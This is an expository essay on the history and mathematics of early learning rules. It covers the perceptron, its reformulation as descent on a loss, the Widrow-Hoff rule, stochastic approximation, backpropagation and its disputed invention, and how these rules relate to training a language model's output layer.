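Rosenblatt was trying to explain memory, not to formalize induction. In 1958 he described two theories. In the first, the brain stores coded images and recognizes a thing by comparing it with them. In the second, which he traced to British empiricism, the brain may never record images. Instead, experience creates new connections, and a new stimulus that uses the same connections produces the same response without any comparison. He took the empiricist side, and credited the assumptions behind his model to Hebb, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the cyberneticians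 Ross Ashby and Albert Uttley, among others.

One of those assumptions was Rosenblatt's view that similarity depends on the physical organization of the perceiving system as well as on the shapes themselves. That organization develops through contact with a particular environment, so two systems with different wiring could generalize differently from the same examples. Like Hume's appeal to habit, Rosenblatt's theory is an empiricist explanation of inductive inference, but it adds a mechanism and equations that predict how well that mechanism should work.

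In a later passage that Pasquinelli quotes, Rosenblatt called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". This counts for little against a claim about the method, because the five tests concern what a procedure does and what people have proved about it. It would count heavily against a claim about Rosenblatt's intentions, where Solomonoff has the better case. Rosenblatt also calculated accuracy on new pictures, whereas the mathematicians of 1954 never asked about new cases.

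## Rewriting the rule as descent on a loss

The perceptron rule corrects errors one at a time. Most programs that learn from examples today instead lower the average of a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is, given the label. We can also derive the perceptron rule by lowering a loss, but only one with some odd properties. Textbook authors disagree about how much this derivation explains.

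### Following a slope

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. If the slope for one weight is 3, raising that weight by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. Gradient descent moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the average loss over the training examples most steeply:

w ← w - η × gradient

The step size η sets how far the weights move. Each step of full gradient descent uses every example, which is slow when there are millions of them. Stochastic gradient descent draws one or a few examples at random and uses only their gradient. A single example can give a poor direction, but the average gradient over all possible draws is the full gradient.

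The obvious loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss equal to the error rate. Gradient descent can't use this zero-one loss because its slope is zero wherever it is defined. If an example labelled +1 has a score of -0.3, a slight change to the weights might raise the score to -0.29, but the answer is still wrong and the loss is still 1. The loss changes only when the score crosses zero, and there it jumps, so the slope is undefined. The usual remedy is to minimize a surrogate loss, which changes gradually with the score, in the hope that this will also lower the error rate.

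### A loss that gives the perceptron rule

The surrogate that leads to the perceptron rule is

max(0, -y(w·x))

The loss is zero for an example on the right side of the line, and otherwise it equals the size of the score. Suppose x = (1,2) has the label +1 and the weights are (-1,0). The score is -1, so the loss is 1. Raising the first weight by a small amount h raises the score by h and lowers the loss by h, while raising the second weight by h lowers the loss by 2h. The gradient is therefore (-1,-2), which is -yx. For an example on the right side, the gradient is zero. A gradient descent step with η = 1 therefore adds yx to the weights after a wrong answer and changes nothing after a right one, as the perceptron rule does.

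At a score of zero, the loss has a kink, with a gradient of -yx on one side and zero on the other. Any value between the two, called a subgradient, can be used in place of the gradient there. Matching the perceptron rule requires -yx, because the rule counts a score of zero as an error. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression*, make this choice when they describe the perceptron as stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 1.

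Zero weights have a loss of zero, the lowest possible value, whatever the data. In the OR run, the average loss rises from 0 to 0.75 after the first correction, returns to 0 after the second, rises to 0.25 after the third, and returns to 0 after the fourth. It stays at 0 from then on, but training takes five more corrections because an example with a score of zero counts as an error even though it has no loss.

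If the data aren't linearly separable, the weights with the lowest loss may be useless. For XOR, only zero weights have a loss of zero, because the four values of y(w·x) always add up to zero. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, report that when no line separates the examples, a perceptron's weights usually drift towards zero. When the weights are near zero, a single correction can change many answers.

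The second oddity is that the gradient jumps. If a loss is smooth, its slope flattens out near the minimum, so the steps become smaller. Every full gradient step lowers such a loss if η is below 2/L, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. The perceptron's loss has no such L, because the gradient for an example is as large for a near miss as for a bad error, then drops to zero once the example is classified correctly. A smaller step size does not help, because when training starts from zero weights, it shrinks the weights in the same proportion.

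### The Widrow-Hoff rule

Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, published a rule that looks much like the perceptron's but measures error differently. It uses the difference between the label and the score, not the difference between the label and the predicted sign. The loss is the squared error ½(y - w·x)², and one step is

w ← w + η(y - w·x)x

According to Widrow and Lehr, the perceptron rule and the Widrow-Hoff rule appeared within months of each other in 1960, after independent work in 1959. The Widrow-Hoff rule also began as a method of error correction. Its inventors wanted to reduce the error on the current example while disturbing the responses to earlier ones as little as possible. The smallest change in the weights that produces a given change in the score is a multiple of x, because any part at right angles to x leaves the score unchanged. They did not discover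 until several months later that the rule follows a gradient of the squared error, and they then named it LMS, for "least mean square".

The step size η matters for this rule because each update multiplies the error on its example by 1 - η|x|². The squared length of (1,2) is 5, so a step size of 0.1 halves the error and a step size of 0.2 removes it. With a step size of 1, repeated updates on this example would turn an error of 2 into -8, then 32, and so on without limit.

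The squared error has a minimum at finite weights for any finite list of examples, separable or not. For the OR examples, the minimum is at (-0.5,1,1), which defines the same line as the perceptron's (-1,2,2). In the noisy OR data, where one of the 40 labels is wrong, the minimum moves to (-0.45,0.9,0.9), which still defines the same line, whereas the wrong label spoiled the perceptron's final weights. For XOR, the minimum is at zero weights, which at least shows that the inputs don't help a weighted sum predict the label.

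The disadvantage is that the rule, like Fisher's method, can fail on separable examples. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 have the label -1, and 2 and 9 have the label +1. The squared error is smallest for the score 0.2x - 0.6, which puts the threshold at 3 and misclassifies the example at 2. The example at 9 causes this, because a steeper line with its threshold between 1 and 2 would give it a score far above 1, which counts as a large error. The perceptron rule makes no correction for that example once it is on the right side of the threshold. Taking the examples in the order listed, the perceptron rule makes nine corrections and stops with a threshold of 1.5.

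### Stochastic approximation

Training on noisy gradients also has an older source, unrelated to classifiers. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) wanted to find the input level at which the average result of an experiment reaches a given value. The experimenter has no formula for the average and sees only individual results, which vary by chance. For example, the goal might be to find the dose of a drug to which half of all subjects respond, when each trial shows only whether one subject responded to one dose.

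Their method adjusts the dose after every trial:

next dose = dose + aₙ(½ - yₙ)

Here yₙ is 1 if the nth subject responded and 0 if not, so a response lowers the dose and no response raises it. The steps aₙ shrink like 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the method can reach the right dose from any starting point. The squares of the steps have a finite sum, which limits the total effect of chance. Robbins and Monro proved that the doses converge to the right one if the chance of a response never falls as the dose rises and is strictly rising at the right dose.

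Robbins and Monro's method applies to training because a smooth loss has a gradient of zero at its minimum. Finding the minimum therefore means finding weights at which the average gradient is zero, and each random example gives one noisy measurement of that gradient. Robbins and Monro presented the method as a way to solve an equation and did not mention descent. According to Lai's *Stochastic approximation* (2003), their idea later became important in optimization, control and signal processing.

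The perceptron rule uses a fixed step size. If the examples are separable, it eventually makes no more errors and stops updating, so its convergence proof requires none of Robbins and Monro's conditions.

### Four losses compared

Logistic regression turns the score w·x into a probability that the label is +1, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(-w·x)). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. Like the other losses, this loss depends only on m = y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The methods in the table all add a multiple of yx to the weights and differ only in the multiple.

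| Loss | Formula | Multiple of yx added |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | max(0, -m) | η if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 - m) | η if m < 1, otherwise 0 |
| Squared | ½(1 - m)² | η(1 - m) |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(-m)) | η/(1 + e^m) |

The next table shows one step on x = (1,2) with the label +1, first from weights that misclassify this example and then from weights that classify it correctly.

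| Method | Step size | From (-1,0), score -1 | New score | From (1,1), score 3 | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1 | (0,2) | 4 | (1,1) | 3 |
| Squared error | 0.1 | (-0.8,0.4) | 0 | (0.8,0.6) | 2 |
| Logistic | 1 | (-0.27,1.46) | 2.66 | (1.05,1.09) | 3.24 |

The perceptron does nothing when the answer is right. This allows training to end, but possibly with a small margin.

The squared-error step moves the weights back from (1,1) because the score of 3 is above the target of 1. This keeps the weights from growing and makes sense if the label is a quantity to predict. For a classifier it is a drawback, because it moves the score of a correctly classified example closer to the decision threshold.

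The logistic correction equals η times the model's probability for the wrong label, which is 73% in the first case and 5% in the second. It corrects bad errors almost fully, and examples close to the line continue to push it away after they are classified correctly. However, training has no natural end if the weights separate the examples, because doubling the weights then always lowers the loss, so no finite weights reach the minimum.

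C. H. Mays combined the first two methods in a doctoral thesis that Widrow and Lehr describe. One of Mays's rules makes the Widrow-Hoff correction only if the answer is wrong or the score is closer to zero than a chosen level, so examples with high scores on the right side no longer disturb the weights. Mays proved that this rule separates any separable examples in finitely many steps if the level is between 0 and 1. A second rule makes a correction like the perceptron's under the same conditions. This second rule typically does much better than the original perceptron on inseparable data, because the required score tends to drive the weights away from zero. The hinge loss has a similar requirement, since it is zero only when m is at least 1.

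### Is the perceptron rule gradient descent?

Hardt and Recht present the perceptron as stochastic gradient descent on

average of max(0, 1 - y(w·x)) + (λ/2)|w|²

The first part is the hinge loss. The second is a penalty on long weight vectors, and the number λ sets its strength. After drawing an example, one step is

w ← (1 - ηλ)w + ηyx if y(w·x) is below 1

w ← (1 - ηλ)w otherwise

With η = 1 and λ = 0, this is the version of the perceptron in their book, which also corrects right answers that have low scores. Novikoff analysed a different rule. If λ is above zero, the weights shrink even when no correction is due.

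Zero weights no longer minimize the loss automatically, because their average hinge loss is now 1 instead of 0. For the AND examples, the minimum is at (-3,2,2), the weights with the largest margin, for any positive λ up to 1/28. The original rule stopped at (-4,3,2). Training a support vector machine means minimizing this penalized loss.

Orabona stresses that the original perceptron rule is "not simply" subgradient descent on some sequence of losses. He reasons that his bound on the rule's errors holds simultaneously for the hinge loss and its powers, even though the rule uses none of these losses.

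Taken literally, this conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, since subgradient steps on max(0, -y(w·x)) reproduce every correction the perceptron makes. But lowering that loss does not explain why the rule works. Orabona's own proof treats the perceptron as subgradient descent on a different sequence of losses. Each loss is -y(w·x) if the rule gets the example wrong and zero if it gets it right, so the sequence isn't known until the rule has made its errors.

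These losses can be negative, which turns out to be essential. A general theorem limits how far the total loss of subgradient descent can exceed that of any fixed vector u of length 1. For the best step size, the limit is R√M, where M is the number of errors and R is the greatest length of an example. We can assume the best step size because the perceptron makes the same errors with any. The perceptron's own total is at least zero, since y(w·x) is never positive at an error. A separator u with margin γ has a total of at most -γM. Therefore

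γM ≤ R√M

and M is at most (R/γ)², the ceiling from the convergence theorem. With max(0, -y(w·x)), the separator's total would be 0 instead of -γM, and the same argument would give no limit on errors.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic. Part of the disagreement arises because Hardt and Recht describe a modified rule, and the rest is about what counts as gradient descent. The original rule qualifies if it is enough that some loss reproduces the corrections, but not if lowering the loss also has to explain the result, because zero weights already minimize the loss. The second standard is more useful because it separates methods that we can understand by studying the minimum of their loss from those that we cannot.

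### Gradient descent with very large steps

Recent work connects the two methods in another way. Tyurin (2024), in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*, studied gradient descent on the average logistic loss of n examples, using all of them at every step. If v stands for the weights divided by the step size η, each step becomes

v ← v + (1/n) × sum of yx/(1 + e^(ηy(v·x)))

As η grows, the fraction 1/(1 + e^(ηy(v·x))) approaches 1 for every misclassified example and 0 for every correctly classified one. In the limit, the step adds yx/n for each misclassified example and nothing for the others. This is a batch perceptron, which makes all its corrections at once instead of one at a time. The exception is an example with a score of exactly zero, which gets half a correction because its fraction is ½. If the weights start at zero, this happens to every example on the first step.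 Tyurin assumes in his proof that it does not happen again, which is true of almost all data.

OR shows what this looks like. The table gives gradient descent on the logistic loss with a step size of 100.

| Steps taken | Weights | Average loss | Examples not yet right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0,0,0) | 0.69 | 4 |
| 1 | (25,25,25) | 6.25 | 1 |
| 2 | (0,25,25) | 0.17 | 1 |
| 3 | (-12.5,25,25) | 0.000003 | 0 |

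The first step makes the loss nine times as large, but two steps later the weights define the same line as (-1,2,2). OR is one of the rare cases with a later tie. Before the third step, (1,0,0) has a score of zero, so the first weight moves by 12.5 instead of 25. With a step size of 1, the loss falls at every step, but it takes about 20 steps to get all four examples right.

Tyurin found the same pattern in experiments with 5,000 images from two classes. Larger steps gave higher and more erratic losses at first but reached perfect accuracy on the training images sooner. He concluded that the logistic loss is an unreliable measure of how close training is to finding a separator.

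His upper bound for the batch perceptron is n(R/γ)² steps, n times the bound for the ordinary one, and he proved that some dependence on n is unavoidable. In his worst case, the dataset has one example of one class and n - 1 of the other. The single example is the only one misclassified for a long time, and each correction on it has a weight of 1/n. Dividing each correction by the number of misclassified examples instead of n brings the bound back to (R/γ)². A corresponding change to logistic regression cut training on such a dataset from 308 steps to two, but on ordinary clothing images with balanced classes, the unmodified method was slightly faster.

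Zhang and colleagues let the step size grow as the loss falls, making it roughly η divided by the current average loss. If the examples have a length of at most 1, then after 1/γ² steps the average of all the weights so far has a loss of at most e^(-γ²η/4). We can make this loss as small as we like by choosing a large enough η. The next table compares this with earlier results but leaves out constants and minor factors, so its last column is only a rough guide.

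| Step sizes | Steps to bring the average loss below ε | With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Small and constant | 1/(γ²ε) | 100,000,000 |
| Large and constant | 1/(γ²√ε) | 100,000 |
| Small, growing as the loss falls | ln(1/ε)/γ² | 1,400 |
| Large, growing as the loss falls | 1/γ² | 100 |

They also proved that this speed requires the temporary increases in loss. If the step sizes in their method keep the loss from rising, the number of steps has to grow with ln(1/ε) on some data.

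They also prove that, on some data with enough examples, any method that builds its weights from the gradients of one example at a time needs at least 1/(2γ²) steps to find a separator. The perceptron's limit of 1/γ² corrections is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible guarantee for such methods. Comparing step counts favors gradient descent, though, because each of its steps uses all n examples, while a perceptron correction uses only one.

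Musat and Boumal (2026) proved in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* that a constant step size can also reach any target loss in a number of steps that does not depend on the target. Their theorem covers any number of classes. For two classes and examples of length at most 1, the number of steps is at most 2n/γ² + 1. For the OR examples, rescaled to fit, this bound is 217, and the run above took three steps. Raising the step size from 100 to 1,000 still takes three steps but lowers the final loss to less than 10⁻⁵⁴.

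Both runs end with the same line, so the second predicts no better than the first. Its loss is lower only because its weights are ten times as long. The theorem also requires a step size that is hard to know in advance, because it depends on how close the scores come to a tie while the batch perceptron runs. Musat and Boumal proved that with three or more inputs, no formula based only on n and γ can replace this quantity.

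Logistic regression also loses an advantage when the steps are very large. With small steps, the weights slowly turn towards the separator with the largest margin, as other researchers proved in 2018. Tyurin notes that the batch perceptron generally does not find that separator, and he expects larger steps to slow the approach to it. All these guarantees assume that the examples are separable. Musat and Boumal note from earlier work that when they are not, gradient descent with large steps can cycle through the same weights forever, as the perceptron does on XOR.

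## From one layer to many: what today's training kept and changed

Every procedure described so far trains one layer of weights and takes the inputs as given. When those inputs can't express a rule, as with XOR, a person has to add better ones, such as the product x₁x₂. A network with several layers can learn such inputs from the examples, but only if training can also correct the weights of the units in the middle. No good way of doing this was widely known until 1986.

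### The missing answers

A hidden unit lies between the inputs and the output. Suppose a network has two hidden units, and each outputs 1 if its score is above zero and 0 otherwise. The first has the weights (-1,2,2) and computes OR, and the second has the weights (-3,2,2) and computes AND. The output unit takes their outputs as its inputs and has the weights (-1,2,-2).

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Output score | XOR label |
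|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | -1 | -1 |

This was easy because we knew what each hidden unit should do. A training procedure has only the labels in the last column. Suppose the second hidden unit starts out computing OR as well. The input (0,1) then gets an output score of 2 - 2 - 1 = -1, which is wrong. Changing the output weights can't fix this, because both hidden units give 1 for (0,1) and for (1,1), which have opposite labels. A hidden unit has to change, but the label gives the right answer only for the output.

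Gradient descent needs only the effect of each weight on the loss, but an all-or-nothing unit, like the zero-one loss, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. A slight change to a hidden weight therefore usually has no effect on the output.

Removing the thresholds gives every unit a slope but makes the hidden layer useless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. For example, 2(x₁ + x₂) - 3(x₁ - x₂) equals -x₁ + 5x₂, which a single unit could compute.

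### Rosenblatt's procedure of 1962

Rosenblatt recognized the first difficulty, writing that the experimenter supplies the desired response but the desired state of an association cell is unknown. He looked for a rule that would correct each cell using only the signals at that cell, its outgoing connections and the errors of the units it feeds.

He first proved that such a rule can fail if it is deterministic. His example has two sensors, two association cells and two response units, and each sensor should switch on a different response unit. If all the connections start with equal values, the two association cells are always in the same state. A deterministic rule therefore corrects them identically, so they stay identical, and two identical cells can't solve the problem.

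His answer, the "back-propagating error correction procedure", makes some of the corrections at random:

1. Compare each response unit with its desired response.
2. If an active cell is pushing a response unit towards a wrong answer, choose that cell for switching off, with probability p₁.
3. If an inactive cell would push a wrong response unit towards the right answer, choose it for switching on, with probability p₂.
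4. If an inactive cell would push the wrong way or has no effect, choose it for switching on with a smaller probability, p₃. This keeps cells from dropping out permanently.
5. Apply the ordinary perceptron correction to the connections into each chosen cell.

Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds a solution in finite time with probability 1 if one exists, provided that the connections to the response units are bounded. The proof gives no limit on how long the procedure takes. It shows only that the hidden connections will keep reaching states that allow a solution, and eventually stay in such a state long enough for the output layer to find it. Rosenblatt pointed out that changing every connection at random until the errors stop would also succeed eventually, so the theorem is weak evidence for the method.

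The simulations gave mixed results. When the probabilities were large, the hidden connections could change while the output layer was still adjusting to the old ones, which slowed learning. Rosenblatt therefore corrected the output layer first and changed the hidden connections only if the error remained. In one test, small perceptrons of 20 cells had to tell horizontal from vertical bars. Perceptrons with 50 connections per cell did worse than those with four when the connections were fixed, but better once training could change them. The procedure made little difference to the perceptrons with four connections per cell.

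Other groups also got stuck. Widrow and Lehr report that Widrow's laboratory moved to signal processing after failing to find learning rules for several adaptive layers. At the Stanford Research Institute, Duda and Nilsson (1965) wrote in *Calculus of Networks of Adaptive Elements* that the theory for a single threshold unit was well developed, but that the theory for networks of such units was incomplete "despite considerable effort and some interesting and hard-won results".

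### Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve

Progress came from using hidden units whose output changes gradually. In an article for the instrument maker HORIBA, the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari recalls that nobody found a good way to train the hidden layers because everyone was using units that output only 0 or 1. His remedy was stochastic gradient descent, which he published in 1967.

The abstract of Amari's *A Theory of Adaptive Pattern Classifiers* (1967) describes corrections for linear classifiers and extends them to more general ones, including some with boundaries made of several straight pieces. It does not mention layers, but Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, say that the purpose was to train hidden units. They describe a simulation from a Japanese book of 1968 in which a network with two inputs learned, in 25 steps, to separate two classes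 that no single line could separate. The simulation supports Amari's claim to have trained hidden units by gradient descent, although training a large network also requires an efficient way to calculate the gradient.

The usual smooth unit of the 1980s turns its score a into an output h between 0 and 1 with the formula from logistic regression, h = σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(-a)). The slope of this curve is h(1 - h), which is never exactly zero.

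### Backpropagation on a small network

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus, which states that slopes multiply along a chain of effects. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Hidden unit j has weights wⱼ and output hⱼ = σ(wⱼ·x). The output unit has the score

s = v₀ + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

and p = σ(s) is the predicted probability that the label is +1. With the logistic loss, the output's error signal is

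e = t - p

where t is 1 for the label +1 and 0 for the label -1. The slope of the loss with respect to s is -e, so a step of gradient descent adds ηehⱼ to each output weight vⱼ and ηe to v₀.

A hidden weight affects the loss through a longer chain. Raising the weight on input xᵢ changes the hidden unit's score at a rate of xᵢ. This changes the unit's output at a rate of hⱼ(1 - hⱼ), which changes s at a rate of vⱼ, which changes the loss at a rate of -e. Multiplying the four rates gives the slope. The hidden unit therefore has an error signal of its own,

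dⱼ = e × vⱼ × hⱼ(1 - hⱼ)

and its correction is

wⱼ ← wⱼ + ηdⱼx

This has the same form as the perceptron rule, except that it multiplies the input by a graded error instead of a label of +1 or -1.

The next example uses the XOR input (1,1), whose label is -1, and a step size of 1. The first weight in each list is for the constant input.

| Unit | Weights before | Output | Error signal | Weights after |
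|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 1 | (0,1,1) | 0.881 | -0.056 | (-0.056, 0.944, 0.944) |
| Hidden 2 | (-1,1,1) | 0.731 | 0.106 | (-0.894, 1.106, 1.106) |
| Output | (0,1,-1) | 0.537 | -0.537 | (-0.537, 0.527, -1.393) |

The network gives the label +1 a probability of 0.537, which is too high. The first hidden unit pushes the output up, so its error signal is negative, -0.537 × 1 × 0.105 = -0.056. The second pushes the output down, so its signal is positive, -0.537 × (-1) × 0.197 = 0.106. The second signal is larger in size because that unit is on a steeper part of its curve. We can check the second signal by raising the unit's constant weight by 0.01. This raises the unit's output by about 0.002, which lowers the output score by about 0.002 and the loss by about 0.001, or 0.106 × 0.01.

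The update lowers the probability of +1 for this example to 0.23. As with the perceptron, correcting one example can make the output for others wrong. Before the update, the network output +1 for all four XOR inputs. Afterwards it outputs -1 for all four, so two outputs are still wrong.

In a deeper network, a hidden unit may feed many others. Its error signal is then its own slope times the sum of their signals, each multiplied by the connecting weight. A program calculates the signals layer by layer from the output back, which takes about as much computation as calculating the outputs. Changing each weight slightly and measuring the effect would instead take one extra run per weight, or nine for this network and a billion for a network with a billion weights.

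Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, used the squared error instead of the logistic loss. The squared error multiplies the output's error signal by p(1 - p), a factor the logistic loss doesn't have. If the network gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label, this factor makes the correction about a hundred times smaller.

Rumelhart and colleagues also ran into the symmetry that had made Rosenblatt's fixed rules fail. If all the weights start out equal, as they do when a perceptron starts from zero, the hidden units get identical corrections and remain copies of each other. Rosenblatt dealt with this by adding randomness to every correction, while Rumelhart and colleagues needed it only once, to choose small starting weights.

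### What the hidden units learned

Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and all but two runs succeeded. One successful run took 558 passes through the four examples. Both failed runs ended at the same local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change increases the loss. There the network got two inputs right and gave an output of exactly 0.5 for the other two. More hidden units made training faster. With a step size of 0.25, the average number of passes fell from about 245 with two hidden units to about 120 with 32.

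They also tried parity, the problem Minsky and Papert had used to show the limits of perceptrons. A network with four inputs and four hidden units learned it in 2,825 passes. The number of hidden units that switched on equalled the number of inputs that were 0. Every hidden unit was connected to all four inputs, so the result is consistent with the theorem that some cell must be connected to every sensor. The network had learned the weights for those connections, which Minsky and Papert had doubted was possible in general.

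In another task, the network learned to recognize whether a string of six 0s and 1s was symmetric about its centre. Training produced a solution that the researchers had not thought of, with only two hidden units. Each unit gave mirror-image positions weights of equal size and opposite sign, so the inputs from a symmetric string cancelled out. The sizes of the three pairs of weights were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no other string could cancel.

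Most of these experiments trained on every possible input, so they tested whether a network could learn a rule but not whether it could generalize. One experiment that held some back used 25 sequences in which two letters determined the four digits that followed. After training on 20 sequences, the network completed four of the other five correctly, and it completed all five in a repeat of the experiment with different starting weights. On small problems, though, networks sometimes fitted the training examples in ways that failed on new ones.

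Rumelhart and colleagues concluded that Minsky and Papert's pessimism was misplaced, but admitted they could not guarantee a solution to every solvable problem. Papert, unimpressed, told Olazaran that the experiments were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s. If so, slow computers do not explain the delay.

### Who invented it

The calculation is older than its use in neural networks. Vapnik dates it to 1963, in work on how best to steer a system through many stages, a type of control problem. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), the first explicit and efficient version for arbitrary networks of calculations was apparently in a 1970 master's thesis by Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finn, who did not mention neural networks.

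Paul Werbos developed the method at Harvard in the early 1970s with neural networks in mind. He told Olazaran that he explained it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and argued that real neurons vary continuously. By his account, Minsky replied that every modeller knew neurons followed the McCulloch and Pitts model. Minsky also remembered the meeting, and told Olazaran that the idea was "certainly trivial" and that the method learned slowly and would usually get stuck at a local minimum. Werbos's thesis committee did not think the idea was enough for a doctorate, so his 1974 thesis applied it to forecasting in political science.

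The rediscoveries came quickly in the 1980s. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that David Parker had independently derived a similar rule and that Yann LeCun had studied a roughly similar one. Werbos believed the idea had reached them by word of mouth. Rumelhart firmly denied this, saying he had not heard of Werbos until well after publication. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) supports the account of independent discovery and adds that Werbos's work went unappreciated until Parker found it.

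*Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Hinton agreed that many people had invented backpropagation before 1986. He saw his group's contribution as showing that backpropagation could learn useful representations in the hidden units. That division of credit is fair. Linnainmaa has the better claim to the general algorithm and Werbos to proposing it for neural networks, but the 1986 experiments gave other researchers a reason to use it.

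It is still odd that Rosenblatt's generation missed it. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* notes that Rosenblatt's 1962 book even covers units with continuous outputs but never uses gradient descent. The essay gives bad luck as the most likely explanation, followed by the general belief that real neurons either fire or do not.

### A language model's last layer

A language model is a network that predicts how a text continues. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but whole words are enough to show the principle. The lower layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers h. The last layer has a weight vector for every word in the vocabulary, and the score of word k is

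sₖ = wₖ·h

The model turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

pₖ = e^(sₖ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

The loss is -ln p for the word that actually comes next. Its slope with respect to sₖ is pₖ - 1 for that word and pₖ for every other word. A gradient descent step therefore adds η(1 - pₖ)h to the correct word's weights and subtracts ηpₖh from every other word's weights.

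Suppose the text is "she poured the tea into the cup", and the model considers only three candidates for the last word.

| Word | Probability | Multiple of h added by gradient descent | Multiple of h added by a multiclass perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.2 | +0.8η | +1 |
| pot | 0.5 | -0.5η | -1 |
| mug | 0.3 | -0.3η | 0 |

A multiclass perceptron predicts the word with the highest score. If that word is wrong, the perceptron adds the input to the correct word's weights and subtracts it from the predicted word's. Duda and Nilsson called such classifiers linear machines and wrote in 1965 that a convergence proof was already known for training them with corrections of a fixed size. Rosenblatt's perceptrons with several response units based their corrections on the desired response minus the obtained one. The language model's correction uses the same difference, with probabilities in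 place of all-or-nothing responses.

The two columns become nearly equal when the model is very confident. If all three scores were ten times as large, the probabilities would be about 0.0001, 0.994 and 0.006, and with a step size of 1 the multiples would be +1.00, -0.99 and -0.01.

If h is (1,2) and the step size is 0.1, one step raises the score of "cup" by 0.4 and lowers those of "pot" and "mug" by 0.25 and 0.15. The probability of "cup" goes from 20% to about 32%. Backpropagation also sends an error signal to the layer below. Using the weights from before the step, this signal equals 0.8 times the weights of "cup", minus 0.5 times those of "pot", minus 0.3 times those of "mug". The lower layers then change so that h fits "cup" better next time.

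Nobody has to label the examples for next-word prediction, because the text already contains the next word. A sentence of ten words gives nine examples. Rosenblatt listed dependence on a trainer who already knew the right responses among the main deficiencies of his simple perceptrons. Next-word prediction is still supervised learning in form, because training corrects each prediction against a known answer, but the writers of the text supplied those answers unintentionally. Developers usually then train the model on chosen examples of good answers and with rewards.

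Text also requires graded corrections. The same words can have different continuations, so no weights could predict every next word. Suppose "cup" follows the tea sentence half the time, "pot" 30% of the time and "mug" 20%. The average correction for each word is proportional to its frequency minus its predicted probability, so the corrections average to zero when the model predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A multiclass perceptron would keep making errors, so its weights would never settle, and its output could not show that "mug" is a reasonable guess.

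### Optimizers and scale

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Rumelhart and colleagues already used gradient descent with momentum, adding about 0.9 times the previous weight change to each new one. Changes that keep the same direction then build up, while those that alternate largely cancel.

Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, also adjusts the step for each weight. It keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If one weight has a steady gradient of 0.001 and another has one of 10, plain gradient descent moves the second 10,000 times as far, but Adam moves both by about η. This deals with the same problem that arose in the perceptron, where the different scales of ages and incomes made the corrections so unequal. AdamW, a variant that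 also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, became the usual choice for language models.

Some developers have since moved to Muon, an optimizer from 2024 that treats each layer's table of weights as a whole. It reshapes the momentum so that a few dominant directions don't make up most of the step. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon that also scales down certain weights when the scores they produce grow too large, according to its 2025 technical report. The model has about a trillion weights, roughly 2.5 billion times as many as a perceptron for the 400-sensor grid. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

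### What was kept and what changed

Training today still repeats Rosenblatt's cycle of predicting, comparing the prediction with the right answer and correcting the weights, but most of the details are different.

| | Perceptron rule | Training a language model on text |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | a person | the next word in the text |
| Prediction | one class | a probability for every word |
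| When the weights change | only after an error | after right answers too |
| Size of a correction | the same for a near miss and a bad error | larger for a worse prediction |
| Inputs to the last layer | fixed | learned by the layers below |
| Step size | irrelevant when training starts from zero | important, and often different for each weight |
| Guarantee | finitely many errors if the examples are separable | nothing comparable |

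The perceptron convergence proof fails for a network with hidden layers, even when the examples are separable. The proof fixes one separator u and shows that every correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of u. This argument requires each example's inputs to stay the same throughout training. As the hidden layers learn, the inputs they pass to the last layer change, so a vector that separates the examples now may not separate them later. The proof's limit on the length of the weights also fails, because it assumes that weights change only after errors, which is not true of today's training.

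For smooth losses, gradient descent with small enough steps has a much weaker guarantee. It reaches weights where the slope is close to zero, which may be a poor local minimum or a flat region. Amari and colleagues analysed one cause of flat regions. When two hidden units have the same weights, only the sum of their output weights matters, and training can stay near such a setting for a long time before it escapes. They found that in larger networks the interactions between units remove this trap. They also cite evidence that in networks with very many weights, most points with zero slope are not minima, so the loss can still be reduced from there.

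Such results help explain why local minima, which Minsky expected to be fatal, have done so little harm in practice. But developers cannot use them to predict how low the loss will go or how many steps that will take. Training a language model on text therefore has no natural end, as perceptron training does when it completes a pass through the examples without errors. Developers usually stop when they have used the text or computing time they planned for, and measure the result on text they held out of training.
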